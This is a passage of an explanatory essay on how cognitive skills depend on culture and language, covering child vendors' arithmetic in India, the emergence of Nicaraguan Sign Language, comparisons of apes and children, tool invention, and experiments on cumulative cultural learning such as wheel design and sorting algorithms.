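The researchers then gave the children a standard Indian school test. Only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a single digit, and 54% could do two-digit subtraction. Only 3% could solve a similar division problem read aloud to them, so reading was not the main difficulty. Yet a sale like the one above requires more steps than either kind of school problem.

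Most of these vendors had attended school. Of the 201, 141 were enrolled and had completed about six grades on average. Only 13% of the whole group had left before the end of grade 4, when schools teach division. Luria's peasants and the unschooled children in Kunene may have struggled with decontextualized tasks because they had never seen anything like them, but most of the Kolkata vendors must have seen such tasks at school.

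The vendors were also less accurate when a sale was unfamiliar. On two made-up sales with unfamiliar goods and prices, the Kolkata vendors averaged only 52%. In Delhi, where the team tested another 400 vendors, 96% solved a hypothetical sale of their own goods at the usual price. That fell to 88% with a new price and 69% when the sale included a second item. They had clearly learned more than a table of prices, but they became less accurate as they had to keep more new information in mind.

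### Pupils who had never worked in a market

The researchers also tested pupils at nearby government schools in Delhi, who sold plastic goods in a pretend market. The table compares these pupils with the Delhi vendors. The first three rows come from one study and the last three from a later one.

| Task | Vendors | Pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Written school division | 15% | 56% |
| Hypothetical sales, paper allowed | 76% | 96% |
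| Real sales (vendors) or pretend sales (pupils), no time limit | 96–99% | 51–69% |
| Real sales (vendors) or timed pretend sales without paper (pupils) | 85% | 10% |
| Spoken subtraction and division, paper allowed | 45% | 59% |
| Word problem about shopping, no paper | 36% | 1% |

In the word problem, a boy called Vishal takes 200 rupees to market. Peas cost 100 rupees a kilogram there, and tomatoes cost 90. He pays 45 rupees for 450 grams of peas and 18 rupees for 200 grams of tomatoes, so he has 137 left. The researchers chose this problem because pupils knew the format and vendors knew the task. After a second attempt with a hint, 50% of vendors and 5% of pupils had solved it.

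The pupils could answer questions about prices if they had paper and plenty of time, but had difficulty doing several steps in their heads. Even on paper, their methods were often slow. Some worked out 24 × 8 by adding eight 24s, and 17% made extensive use of tally marks or similar counting methods. Older Indian students also have trouble applying school methods. Banerjee and his colleagues cite a national survey in which 35% of students who could solve an abstract division problem could not work out how many purifying tablets to put in a large pot of water.

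These comparisons are not perfectly fair. In Delhi, the researchers accepted prices that were one or five rupees from the exact answer, because vendors often round them. This raises the vendors' market scores relative to their school test scores, although the pupils in the pretend market got the same allowance. The pupils had completed about one more grade on average than the vendors, and a game with plastic vegetables may have distracted them. Child labour is illegal in India, so the researchers had no official list from which to draw a random sample. Children who are bad at mental arithmetic may also be less likely to keep a job that involves handling money.

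### Why the skills did not transfer

Vendors often broke a hard calculation into easier ones. MIT News' *Study in India shows kids use different math skills* gives the example of solving 43 × 11 by adding 43 to 430 (43 × 10) to get 473. Schools teach written methods that depend on the same base-ten structure, but the vendors had not mastered them. Banerjee and colleagues think that when a problem is presented as it would be in school, vendors abandon their own methods for school methods they have only half learned. The vendors' use of paper fits this explanation. For a hypothetical sale of their own goods, 4% used paper, compared with 58% for abstract problems.

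Banerjee and his colleagues did not observe how the children had learned their methods, but they think it plausible that changing prices and constant time pressure lead vendors to discover them. The children might also have copied the methods from older sellers. In either case, they started with number words, money and a base-ten system that other people had invented, so their arithmetic depended on cultural inheritance even though they learned it outside school.

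Motivation and stress explain little of the gap. Paying Delhi vendors for each correct answer did not detectably change their scores. Encouraging them, or starting with market problems, somewhat reduced the stress they reported but did not improve their subtraction. Vendors who were still in school did almost twice as well on abstract problems as those who had left, but no better on the problem about Vishal.

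Context had only a modest effect when the calculations were the same. Vendors solved 72% of spoken addition and multiplication problems about concrete things and 64% of abstract ones with the same numbers. The pupils did slightly worse with the concrete version, at 73% compared with 78%. A hint to think of an abstract problem in concrete terms did not improve the vendors' results. Unlike the Brazilian adults who imagined a distant planet, these children needed more than a new way to look at the question, probably because they had to connect two methods of calculation they had learned separately.

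## A sign language made by deaf children in Nicaragua

The Nicaraguan homesigners who made mistakes with sets larger than three had each developed gestures at home, among hearing people. Other deaf Nicaraguans met at school as children, and within a few years they shared a language that no adult had taught them.

Before the 1970s, most deaf people in Nicaragua stayed at home and rarely met one another. An expanded school for special education opened in Managua in 1977, and a vocational school followed in 1981. *Children creating core properties of language* (Senghas, Kita and Özyürek, 2004) reports that the two programs began with about 50 deaf pupils and had more than 200 by 1981. Teachers taught in Spanish, with little success, but the children gestured to each other on the bus and in the schoolyard. By the mid-1980s, deaf teenagers were also meeting at weekends.

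Coppola (2020) explains in *Sociolinguistic sketch* that each child brought a different set of homesigns to school. The pupils soon settled on a rudimentary sign language, and children who arrived later learned it from them. The early signers had very little contact with other sign languages. A Swedish association that supported deaf Nicaraguans provided limited exposure to Swedish signing, and videos in American Sign Language arrived through the internet only after about 2010.

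Homesigns probably don't grow into a full language at home because hearing relatives use them only with the deaf person, never with each other. Coppola describes an experiment in which people watched a homesigned sentence, such as "a man pushes a chair", and tried to match it to an event. Users of American Sign Language who had never seen these homesigns did better than people who communicated with the homesigners every day. Coppola estimates that only about 5% of deaf children in Nicaragua attend school. Many still grow up as homesigners, so researchers can compare them with people who learned the new language.

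### Splitting a movement into two signs

When a ball rolls down a hill, the rolling and the descent happen at the same time. Linguists call the rolling the manner of the movement and the descent its path. English uses a separate word for each, "rolling" and "down", but a hand can show both at once by circling as it moves down.

Senghas and her colleagues tested 30 deaf people who had begun signing by the age of six, in three cohorts of ten based on when they had joined the signing community. Each person watched a cartoon and retold it to another signer. Siegal's commentary on the study describes one scene, in which a cat that has swallowed a bowling ball wobbles down a steep road. Ten hearing people told the story in Spanish, and the researchers analysed only their gestures. The table covers expressions that showed both manner and path.

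| Group | Both in one movement | In separate movements |
|---|---|---|
| Gestures of Spanish speakers | 100% | 0% |
| First cohort (joined before 1984) | 73% | 27% |
| Second cohort (1984–1993) | 32% | 78% |
| Third cohort (after 1993) | 38% | 73% |

The last two rows add up to more than 100% because one expression could do both. The signs looked much like the gestures of hearing people, so the children probably based them on those gestures. But the hearing speakers never split a movement in two, so the children can't have copied the split from them.

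Separate signs are useful because people can recombine them. Someone with one sign for rolling and another for descending can also describe a ball that rolls along level ground or a cat that climbs down a pipe. But "roll, descend" could also mean that something rolled first and then went down. To show that the two things happened together, some signers repeated the first sign after the second, as in "roll descend roll". They could also place this whole group between two uses of another sign, as in "waddle, roll descend roll, waddle". Members of all three cohorts used this kind of pattern, but the Spanish speakers never used it in their gestures.

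Members of the first cohort were already teenagers when younger pupils made splitting movements the usual form, and they never fully adopted it. Senghas and her colleagues conclude that children can reorganize a language in ways that adolescents and adults can't. But the first cohort had also started learning as children, yet they split movements in only about a quarter of their expressions. Younger learners apparently went further because they had an existing language to build on, which is how cumulative culture usually grows.

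Getz (2015), in *The Developmental Trajectory of Combinatorial Patterning in Nicaraguan Sign Language*, objects that splitting a movement into parts is not yet grammar. Researchers would need to show that signers use each part consistently, in many contexts and according to rules. Signers of mature sign languages often express manner and path in a single movement built from meaningful parts. Getz therefore predicts that Nicaraguan signers will return to single movements, but with this added structure, and sees a hint of this in small differences between the second and third cohorts. With ten people in each cohort, those differences could easily be due to chance.

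Even if the objection about how far the language had developed by 2004 is right, the children still contributed to it. Senghas and her colleagues point out that children learning American Sign Language also break complex verbs into a series of signs at first, although the adults around them don't. So children seem inclined to break whatever signing they see into a sequence of smaller signs. That is hard to reconcile with Heyes's view that people get language entirely from other people, and fits Pinker's view better. But the inclination may not have evolved for language. Getz notes that children might break things into small pieces simply because they can't process much at once.

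### Knowing that somebody else is wrong

A person who understands false belief can predict that someone with wrong information will act on it. Psychologists often test this with a story about a moved object. In the version Scientific American describes, pictures show two boys putting a toy under a bed. One boy leaves, and the other moves the toy. The participant then chooses a final picture, which shows the first boy coming back and looking either under the bed or in the new place. Most hearing children answer such questions correctly by the age of four or five.

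Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, gave this test to adults from the first cohort and to adolescents and young adults who had learned the later form of the language. Both groups also described short videos designed to prompt them to talk about what people think and know. Tager-Flusberg (2011) reports in *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* that only people who used signs such as "think" and "know" passed the picture test, and all of them had learned the later form. The older signers failed despite having had more years to watch how people behave.

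Two years later, Pyers and Senghas tested most of the same people again. Many of the older signers had by then picked up signs for mental states, apparently from younger people, and Tager-Flusberg reports that they now passed. This is better evidence than a comparison between cohorts, because the same adults improved after their vocabulary grew. It doesn't show that the new signs caused the improvement, because the adults had also seen the test before and had spent two more years in conversation with more fluent signers.

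Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, describe the improvement more cautiously, as partial and limited to some kinds of test. They tested four homesigners aged 26 to 35, six signers from the first cohort, and eight hearing adults with little or no schooling. To avoid relying on language, they had each person experience a false belief before predicting someone else's.

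In one test, the participant saw plates with one, two and four cookies and chose the best plate. Everyone chose the plate with four, then discovered that its cookies were ceramic. A newcomer who hadn't seen any of this came in, and the participant could earn money by predicting which plate the newcomer would choose. In the other test, a matchbox turned out to contain a key, and the participant had to predict whether a newcomer would pair the box with something to light or something to unlock.

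| Group | Passed cookie test | Passed matchbox test |
|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First-cohort signers | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Hearing adults with little or no schooling | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners always predicted that the newcomer would choose the two real cookies, as if the newcomer knew what they knew, so they weren't guessing. They hadn't forgotten the trick either, because then they would have predicted that the newcomer would choose the four, and passed. Once the newcomer had discovered the truth, the homesigners predicted the next choice correctly. They could also say what a person on the other side of a card could see, and they understood that a photograph shows a scene as it was before somebody changed it.

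These groups are too small to show much on their own. If the homesigners and the hearing adults were equally likely to pass the cookie test, all four passes would fall in the hearing group about 14% of the time. For the matchbox test, the figure is 25%.

The hearing adults' scores are a bigger problem for the argument. They had spoken Spanish all their lives, with its words for "know" and "believe", yet at least half failed each test. Either this understanding takes more than language to develop, or the test misses it in people who rarely play such games with strangers, as card sorting may have done in Kunene. Gagne and Coppola also note that hearing people ran the tests. Deaf people often find that hearing people know things they could not have noticed themselves, and may come to assume that a hearing person already knows about the cookies.

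People can also track what others believe without being able to answer an explicit question about it. Tager-Flusberg cites toddlers who look towards the place where a mistaken person will search, but give the wrong answer aloud. She expects that deaf Nicaraguans who failed the picture test would pass one that recorded their eye movements. The homesigners got on well with family and neighbours, so they almost certainly had some understanding of other people's minds. Language probably helps people reason explicitly about false beliefs, but the Nicaraguan evidence can't show whether people need language to understand false beliefs at all.

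### Finding a token in a room with one red wall

Signing about space also changed between cohorts. The first cohort had no consistent way to show left and right, while the second developed clearer conventions. *Evidence from an emerging sign language reveals that language supports spatial cognition* (Pyers, Shusterman and colleagues, 2010) compared adults from the two cohorts, who had learned the language at the same age but about ten years apart.

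Yong describes the tests in *New Nicaraguan sign language shows how language affects thought*. In the first, a researcher hid a token in a corner of a small room with one red wall, then blindfolded the participant and turned them round until they lost their bearings. Diagonally opposite corners of a rectangular room have the same shape (for example, both have the long wall on the left), so a person has to remember something like "left of the red wall" to tell them apart. In the second test, the researcher hid the token in a tabletop model of a room and rotated it.

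The second cohort did better on both tests. In Medical Xpress' *Researchers Find Language Helps People Solve Spatial Problems* (2010), Pyers says that the younger signers did as well as the average college undergraduate. The older signers did significantly worse than undergraduates but better than children. Yong reports that the older signers remembered and understood the tasks as well as the younger group, and Pyers attributes their difficulty to the lack of a consistent sign for "left of".

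That explanation doesn't fit all of the older signers' mistakes. Young children who ignore the red wall still use the shape of the room, so when they are wrong they usually choose the diagonally opposite corner. If the older signers had lacked only a way to express "left of the red wall", they should have made the same mistake. Instead, they chose the three wrong corners about equally often. They took a long time and said the task was very hard, so they may have been trying to reason it out instead of relying on their sense of the room's shape.

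An experiment with children gives more direct evidence that spatial words help. *Late sign language exposure does not modulate the relation between spatial language* describes a game in which children watched an adult hide a card at the top, middle or bottom of one box, then looked for its match in the same position in another. Beforehand, half the children heard the adult use spatial words such as "on", and the other half heard only "right here". The first group did better. But the words may simply have directed their attention for a few minutes, in which case the result would not show that spatial language has the lasting effects Pyers proposes.

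### Reasoning after a stroke

Adults who lose language after acquiring it offer a different test of whether people need language to reason about beliefs. Aphasia is the loss of some or all of a person's language through brain damage, often from a stroke. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2025) cites research by Michael Siegal and Rosemary Varley as evidence that people with aphasia have no marked difficulty understanding other minds. The research suggests that even people with severe aphasia can still reason about beliefs.

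Brain scans support the same conclusion. When people read or hear sentences, they use a set of brain areas that Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues call the language network. It doesn't respond when people do non-verbal tasks that involve numbers, actions or other people's thoughts. Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson therefore argued in 2024 that language is mainly a tool for communication and that thought doesn't depend on it. Piantadosi and Gibson also worked on the Tsimane study that linked exact numbers to counting words, so they evidently think that words make some difference to what people can do.

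Lupyan and colleagues disagree with the 2024 paper. They argue that a skill can develop with the help of language and later run in separate parts of the brain, as often happens when people become expert at something. On their account, a vocabulary is a collection of abstractions that earlier people discovered. Nearly anyone can learn number words, though few individuals could invent them. They also cite as evidence language models, which acquire a wide range of abilities by learning to predict text. They predict that systems trained without language would struggle with analogies and with understanding other minds.

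They also cite studies in which people with aphasia did worse on non-verbal reasoning problems. Some had trouble picking out a single feature, such as the colour a cherry shares with a brick. Good reasoning without language shows that the task doesn't require it, but poor reasoning after a stroke is weaker evidence than it seems. A stroke that damages language areas often damages neighbouring tissue too, so the cause could be the loss of language or the other damage. Experiments on healthy people avoid this problem. Lupyan and colleagues report that interfering with language makes it harder for healthy people to learn rules and attend to a single feature.

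Much of the dispute eases once we distinguish developing a skill from using it. People with aphasia had usually spent decades talking about what others think before they lost their language, so their success shows only that they no longer need language to reason about others' thoughts. The older Nicaraguan signers had reached adulthood with few signs for thoughts, so their failures are evidence about how the skill develops. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* makes a similar argument from deaf children with delayed language. These children pass false-belief tests late even when the tests require almost no language, so they seem to lack practice in the reasoning rather than words for the answer.

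English speakers who couldn't use words while matching sets went back to estimating, so people who count in words need them every time they count exactly. Language seems to help children learn to understand false belief, but not to be necessary once they have learned.

### What the children rebuilt and what they borrowed

Within about 15 years, several hundred children went from unrelated homesigns to a shared language with separable parts and ways to nest one expression inside another. The second cohort added clearer conventions for left and right and richer ways to talk about thoughts. This fits Tomasello's expectation that children who interact will create conventions even without a model. The false-belief results fit better with Heyes's view that people learn to read minds from one another. The first cohort created a language in childhood, but many of its members seem to have learned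 to talk about beliefs only as adults, from younger people.

The children relied on hearing people for the gestures that many signs came from and for the schools and buses where they met one another. They also grew up in a country that already had money, trades and written numbers, so they did not need to invent them.

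## Making tools without being taught

Researchers have also asked what tools people can invent without an example to copy. They have compared small children with apes, and have given children and adults problems that nobody had shown them how to solve.

### The same tests for apes and toddlers

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a reward while its hiding place moved, and six were social, such as following someone's gaze.

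The researchers compared two explanations of human intelligence. If people are generally cleverer than apes, the children should have done better on both kinds of task. The other explanation, which Herrmann and her colleagues call the cultural intelligence hypothesis, is that people mainly evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others. In that case, young children should have a clear lead only on the social tasks. The table shows scores overall and for some individual tasks.

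| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Following a person's gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

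The overall scores fit the cultural intelligence hypothesis well, but they depend heavily on two tasks. The chimpanzees tied with the children on physical tasks largely because of the stick task, which each participant tried only once. On the other three tasks about cause and effect, the children averaged 80% and the chimpanzees 63%. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans might therefore specialize in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. The copying task, which had only three trials, makes up a third of the social score. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees on that score would fall from 38 percentage points to 20.

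Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, argue that comparisons like this one are unfair. The apes were between 3 and 21 years old and took the tests in cages, while the children were two and were not caged. The children had also spent their lives with adults who pointed at things and handed them over. In an older experiment, apes as a group did worse than children at following a pointing gesture to find a hidden object, but the two apes raised by people did about as well as the children.

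The cages probably don't explain much of the gap, since the chimpanzees matched the children on physical tasks under the same conditions. *Testing dogs in ape-like conditions* also describes an experiment in which toddlers used an adult's gestures to find hidden objects almost every time, even from behind a barrier. Upbringing is a more serious problem, because it would affect the social tasks most. The sanctuary apes grew up in close contact with human carers, but that is not the same as growing up in a family. Kalan and Tennie (2026), in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, point out that many captive apes lost their mothers young, and warn against treating deprived animals' scores as the limit of what apes can do.

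The tests may also be too crude to detect differences between species. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which have much smaller brains than apes, and found that they scored broadly the same as apes. If the physical tasks can't reliably distinguish a baboon from a chimpanzee, then similar scores for chimpanzees and children are weaker evidence that their abilities are similar.

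### Simple tools that children reinvent

Chimpanzees use sticks to dip for honey, make holes in termite nests and lever open insect nests. For *Young children spontaneously invent wild great apes’ tool-use behaviours* (2016), Reindl, Beck and colleagues turned 12 such ways wild apes use tools into games with stickers as prizes. In the honey game, a child had to dip a stick into a tube of paint. Fifty British and German children aged two and three tried four games each. They were given a tool for each game but not shown how to use it.

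At least two children found the right use of the tool in 11 of the 12 games. The exception was cracking a nut with a hammer, which only one of 15 children tried, without success. Overall, children used the tool correctly in 66% of attempts and won the game in 32%. In the levering game, 12 of 15 had the right idea but only one had the strength or skill to finish. Children won more often when the game was based on a tool use found in many ape populations (44%) than on one found in few (19%), so the same tool uses seem to be hard for children and apes.

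In *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours*, Neldner, Reindl and colleagues (2020) repeated the games with 74 children from Bushman communities in South Africa and 77 from an Australian city, all aged two to five. In each group, at least one child used the hammer correctly, and at least two worked out the correct tool use in each of the remaining games. The Australian children succeeded 58% of the time and the Bushman children 32%.

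Much of that gap may have arisen because the Bushman children were less likely to pick up the tool in the first place. They did so in only 66% of games, compared with 92% for the Australian children. The games used Plasticine and polystyrene balls, which are common in Australian homes and preschools but much rarer in the Bushman communities. Some of the Bushman children may also have come to the test hungry. The results are good evidence that children can invent these tool uses without a demonstration, but they don't reliably show which group is more inventive.

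The games were also easier than toolmaking. The experimenter had put a suitable object beside each puzzle, so the children only had to work out how to use it.

### Bending a wire into a hook

In *Making tools isn't child's play*, Beck, Apperly and colleagues (2011) gave children a straight pipe cleaner and a piece of string to get a small bucket with a sticker in it out of the bottom of a tall, narrow tube. The solution is to bend the end of the pipe cleaner into a hook, but three- to five-year-olds consistently failed to think of this. Children from the age of four could pick out a hook when given a choice of tools, so they understood what a hook was for.

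*Is tool-making knowledge robust over time and across problems?* (Beck, Cutting and colleagues, 2014) reports that only about half of children succeed by age seven. But in the original study, almost all of those who failed, even at three, could make a hook and use it after watching an adult bend one. The children had the skill to make the tool and knew how it worked, but they didn't think of making it. *Children’s limited tooling ability in a novel concurrent tool use task*, which found the same gap with a different task, compares the problem to tying shoelaces, where a child may be able to make every movement but still be unlikely to work out the knot alone.

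Bushman children also rarely made the hook, although they have more experience of making their own playthings than children who grow up with shop-bought toys. But *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)* reports that orangutans can solve the task without help. It also cites a study in which most four- and five-year-olds made a hook after first using a ready-made one. Having used a hook, they apparently found it much easier to think of making one.

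Children remember what they learn from a demonstration. At one school, none of the 28 younger children, who were about four and a half, had made a hook without help. When Beck and her colleagues returned three months later, 71% did so straight away. The study had no comparison group of children who had never seen a hook, but other children of that age rarely succeed. Children found it harder to apply the idea to other materials. In another experiment, those who had learned to make a hook from a pipe cleaner did not go on to make one by joining pieces of wooden dowel.

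Young children are much better at copying a tool than at inventing it, even when the tool is as simple as a hook. Adults, however, don't need to be shown how to make a hook. Children invent it more often as they get older, and Beck and colleagues found that eight-year-olds already performed at a mature level.

### Building on what others have found

Culture accumulates only if people add something to what they copy. In 2012 Dean, Laland and their colleagues tested this with groups of three- and four-year-old children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. Scientific American's *Sharing the Wealth (of Knowledge)* describes their three-level puzzle box. At the first level, sliding a panel released a reward. The second required sliding a panel and pushing a button, and the third was harder still. Each later level used a trick from the one before and gave a better prize, such as a sparklier sticker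 or a grape.

All three species managed the first level, but most of the chimpanzees and capuchins got no further, while the children did much better. The children talked about the box, taught and copied one another, and shared their stickers. The animals treated the box as a competition, and chimpanzee mothers even took treats from their young. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* adds that the longer solutions spread among the children but never within the animal groups.

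We can't tell from this experiment whether teaching and sharing caused the children's success. The psychologist Robert Kurzban suggested repeating it with children who weren't allowed to talk. The primatologist Frans de Waal pointed out that stickers are easier to share than food. The box also tested only the beginnings of cumulative culture, because a clever child could probably have solved all three levels alone.

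Chimpanzees usually keep to a method they know. But *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* reports that most chimpanzees that had seen a better way to open a box adopted it once the researchers made their old method much less efficient, and that many later combined parts of what they had learned. Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022) confirmed in *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children* that most three- to five-year-olds switch to a better method even when their old one has not been made less efficient.

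Two experiments from 2024 found that animals can learn from others what they don't work out for themselves. At a sanctuary in Zambia, Edwin van Leeuwen and his colleagues gave chimpanzees a machine that released peanuts. None had solved it after three months, but 14 learned to use it after the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups. Alice Bridges and her colleagues got a similar result with bumblebees and a two-step puzzle box. In both experiments, though, people supplied the solution by training the first animal.

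Researchers have a harder time showing that wild animals build on one another's inventions. The primatologist Christophe Boesch argued that chimpanzees' more elaborate techniques, such as getting honey from underground nests, probably grew out of simpler ones, but *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* notes that nobody has directly documented this history. New Caledonian crows cut tools from leaves in three designs, and the areas where they use each design overlap in a way that suggests one developed from another. According to Kalan and Tennie, researchers now broadly agree that all great apes have culture but disagree about which kinds of social learning produce it. No known animal tradition is nearly as complex as an Inuit bow.

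### A wheel that improved without being understood

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich argue that people can improve a tool over generations without understanding why it works. Maxime Derex and his colleagues, including Boyd, tested this in 2019 with students in Lille, France. Each student had five attempts to make a wheel roll as fast as possible down a one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that the student could move to any of 12 positions.

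The wheel goes faster if its weights are close to the axle, which makes it easier to set spinning, and if its centre of mass is high when it is released, which gives it a better start. These two conditions conflict, because raising the centre of mass means moving a weight away from the axle.

The students worked in 14 chains of five. Everyone after the first person in a chain saw the previous person's last two wheels and their speeds. After their own attempts, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that they would be equally fast.

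The average speed of the wheels rose from 124 metres per hour for the first students in a chain to 146 for the fifth, out of a maximum of about 154. The average score on the test of how well students understood the wheels stayed at about 4.5 out of 10, not far above the 3.3 that guessing would give.

In another 14 chains, students also passed on a written theory of how the wheel worked. This made no clear difference to the wheels' speeds. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six got one that covered both factors. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse, probably because they tried a narrower range of wheels.

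Other researchers suspect that understanding mattered more. A team in Lyon led by François Osiurak rebuilt the wheel and wrote a longer test. The team reported in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that understanding rose together with speed.

*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third version of the experiment, with 90 people in Gothenburg. Scores on the original test were again unrelated to wheel speed. But the written theories improved over the first four people in a chain, and people with better theories tended to build faster wheels. Högberg and his colleagues conclude that the test was flawed, because people had practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them. That criticism is fair, but the theories are an imperfect measure too, because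 each person had read the previous person's theory and some of the improvement could have come from copying good sentences.

Derex and his colleagues also accept that the students didn't choose wheels at random. They mostly tried sensible arrangements, which sped up the improvement. So the experiment shows that a design can improve while people still understand it poorly, but not that it can improve when they don't understand it at all.

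The problem was also small enough for trial and error to work well. Four weights with 12 positions each allow 12⁴ = 20,736 wheels. A whole chain tried 25 of them. Someone who tried that many at random and kept the fastest would, on average, have a wheel in the top 4%. The students also only had to move four sliders and saw the result at once, whereas inventing a sorting method means devising a series of steps. A bow maker has many more things to vary and may need days to test each change. In such cases people need either far more generations or some idea of which changes are worth trying.

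*Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* describes an experiment in which people with nobody to learn from still made baskets and improved them over several attempts. The paper attributes this partly to their ability to predict what a change would do. O'Madagain and Tomasello argue that understanding matters most when conditions change. Someone who has copied a technique without knowing why it works can keep using it in the same place with the same materials, but may not know how to adapt it when those materials run out.

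### Burke and Wills at Cooper Creek

In April 1861 the explorers Robert O'Hara Burke, William Wills and John King returned from the north of Australia to their depot at Cooper Creek, in the dry interior. The men who had been waiting for them had left that morning. The three soon ran short of food in a place where the Yandruwandha people lived all year.

The Yandruwandha gave the explorers fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern whose spore cases can be ground into flour. The explorers later gathered and ground nardoo themselves. Wills wrote in his journal that he ate plenty of it but it seemed to give them no nourishment. He and Burke died around the end of June. King found the Yandruwandha again, and they fed and sheltered him until a search party arrived in September.

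Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. One theory is that Burke and Wills developed beriberi, a disease caused by a lack of B1, because they left out steps that made the flour safer. If so, they had copied part of a technique and had no way to tell that the missing part mattered. The Yandruwandha didn't know about vitamins either, but they didn't need to if they followed the whole procedure.

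Joseph Henrich and others use this story, like that of Franklin's expedition, to show that capable adults can starve where other people live well. The story is much weaker evidence about what Burke and Wills could have worked out in better circumstances. They had spent months on hard travel and short rations, and may have had scurvy. They could also have died of plain hunger, since nardoo alone is a poor diet. They had only about two months to learn, and Burke had driven some of the Yandruwandha away by firing his gun.

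King's survival is inconclusive evidence because the Yandruwandha gave him food as well as company. He may have lived because of that food rather than because he learned to feed himself.

People who retell these stories also tend to choose expeditions that ended in disaster. To judge how often stranded travellers feed themselves, we would need a list of all of them, including those who improvised successfully and whose stories are less memorable. The Polar Inuit who lost their kayaks are a better test of what people can reinvent, because they knew their surroundings and had decades to try.

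## A sorting problem solved alone and over twelve generations

The students in Lille who made a wheel roll faster passed on the settings of an object. A method of reasoning is a series of steps, or an algorithm, and people who copy it have to remember what to do at each step. In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) tested how people find and keep algorithms, with 3,450 participants in 20 populations of 12 generations each.

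### Ordering six hidden items

Participants saw six images in a row and had to put them in an order that only the computer knew. They could pick any two images to compare, and the two swapped places only if they were in the wrong order. Participants earned more for finishing with fewer comparisons.

Two methods mattered most. In selection sort, a person compares the first place with every other place in turn, which leaves the lowest item in first place, then does the same for the second place, and so on. In gnome sort, a person compares neighbours. When a pair swaps, the person keeps comparing the item that moved left with its next neighbour on the left, until a pair fails to swap or the item reaches the end of the row. The person then returns to where that sweep started and moves one place along.

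The table runs both methods on four items that start in the order 2, 4, 1, 3.

| Step | Selection sort compares places | Order afterwards | Gnome sort compares places | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 2 4 1 3 | 1 and 2 | 2 4 1 3 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 4 2 3 | 2 and 3 | 2 1 4 3 |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 1 4 2 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 2 4 3 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 1 2 4 3 | 3 and 4 | 1 2 3 4 |
| 5 | 2 and 4 | 1 2 4 3 | 2 and 3 | 1 2 3 4 |
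| 6 | 3 and 4 | 1 2 3 4 | finished | |

Gnome sort saves a step by using what the person already knows. At step 5, the person finds that item 3 is higher than item 2. They already know that item 2 is higher than item 1, so they don't need to compare 3 with 1.

With six items, selection sort always takes 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 comparisons. Gnome sort takes between 5 and 15, and about 11 on average if every starting order is equally likely. But a person using gnome sort has to use the last result to decide what to do next and remember where the sweep began, while selection sort follows the same list of comparisons every time.

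### What people found alone

The 150 people in the first generation worked without help. Of these, 26 used selection sort, 20 used gnome sort, 20 used some other recognizable algorithm, and 84 used none that the researchers could identify. On average, people put the images in the right order on 6.45 of their ten scored trials.

More than one person in eight found gnome sort in a single session, so it was uncommon but well within an individual's ability. An Inuit bow is very different, because nobody could be expected to invent one alone. The experiment can show whether a group keeps a good method that a few of its members have found, but not how groups arrive at methods that no member could have found.

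### Choosing whom to learn from

Each starting group of 15 people became the first generation of two separate populations. In both, people in later generations chose up to three teachers from a sample of eight members of the previous generation, then saw those teachers' demonstrations and written descriptions. In one population of each pair, they could see the candidates' scores before choosing, which made selective social learning possible. In the other, they had to choose without seeing the scores. The paired populations began with the same people and the same discoveries, so luck in the first generation can't explain why they later differed.

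| Group | Mean score (maximum 1) | Mean score in generations 9–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Worked alone | 0.33 | – |
| Chose teachers blindly | 0.399 | 0.433 |
| Chose teachers by their scores | 0.493 | 0.514 |

Selection sort spread early in both kinds of population. It kept spreading where people chose blindly, and dominated nine of the ten populations by the last four generations. Where people could see scores, it began to decline after the third generation, and gnome sort came to dominate eight of the ten. By the last two generations, more than half of the people in those populations used gnome sort.

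Selection sort scores 0.55 when a person carries it out correctly, which is higher than even the best group's average in the table. Many people evidently made mistakes or never settled on a method, including in populations where a better method was common.

Some of the benefit of having teachers could come from more time spent on the problem, since each generation inherits the experience of the one before. Thompson and colleagues therefore had another group work alone for 52 trials, as many as four generations would complete. This group did better than people who had chosen teachers without knowing their scores, but worse than people who had chosen teachers by score. It's unclear how well people would do alone with 156 trials, the total for 12 generations.

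### Good methods and teachable methods

Gnome sort was much harder to pass on. The researchers counted anyone who scored above 0.6 as a high performer, which no one could do using only selection sort. Of the people who learned from a high performer, 35% became one. But 85% of high performers had learned from another high performer.

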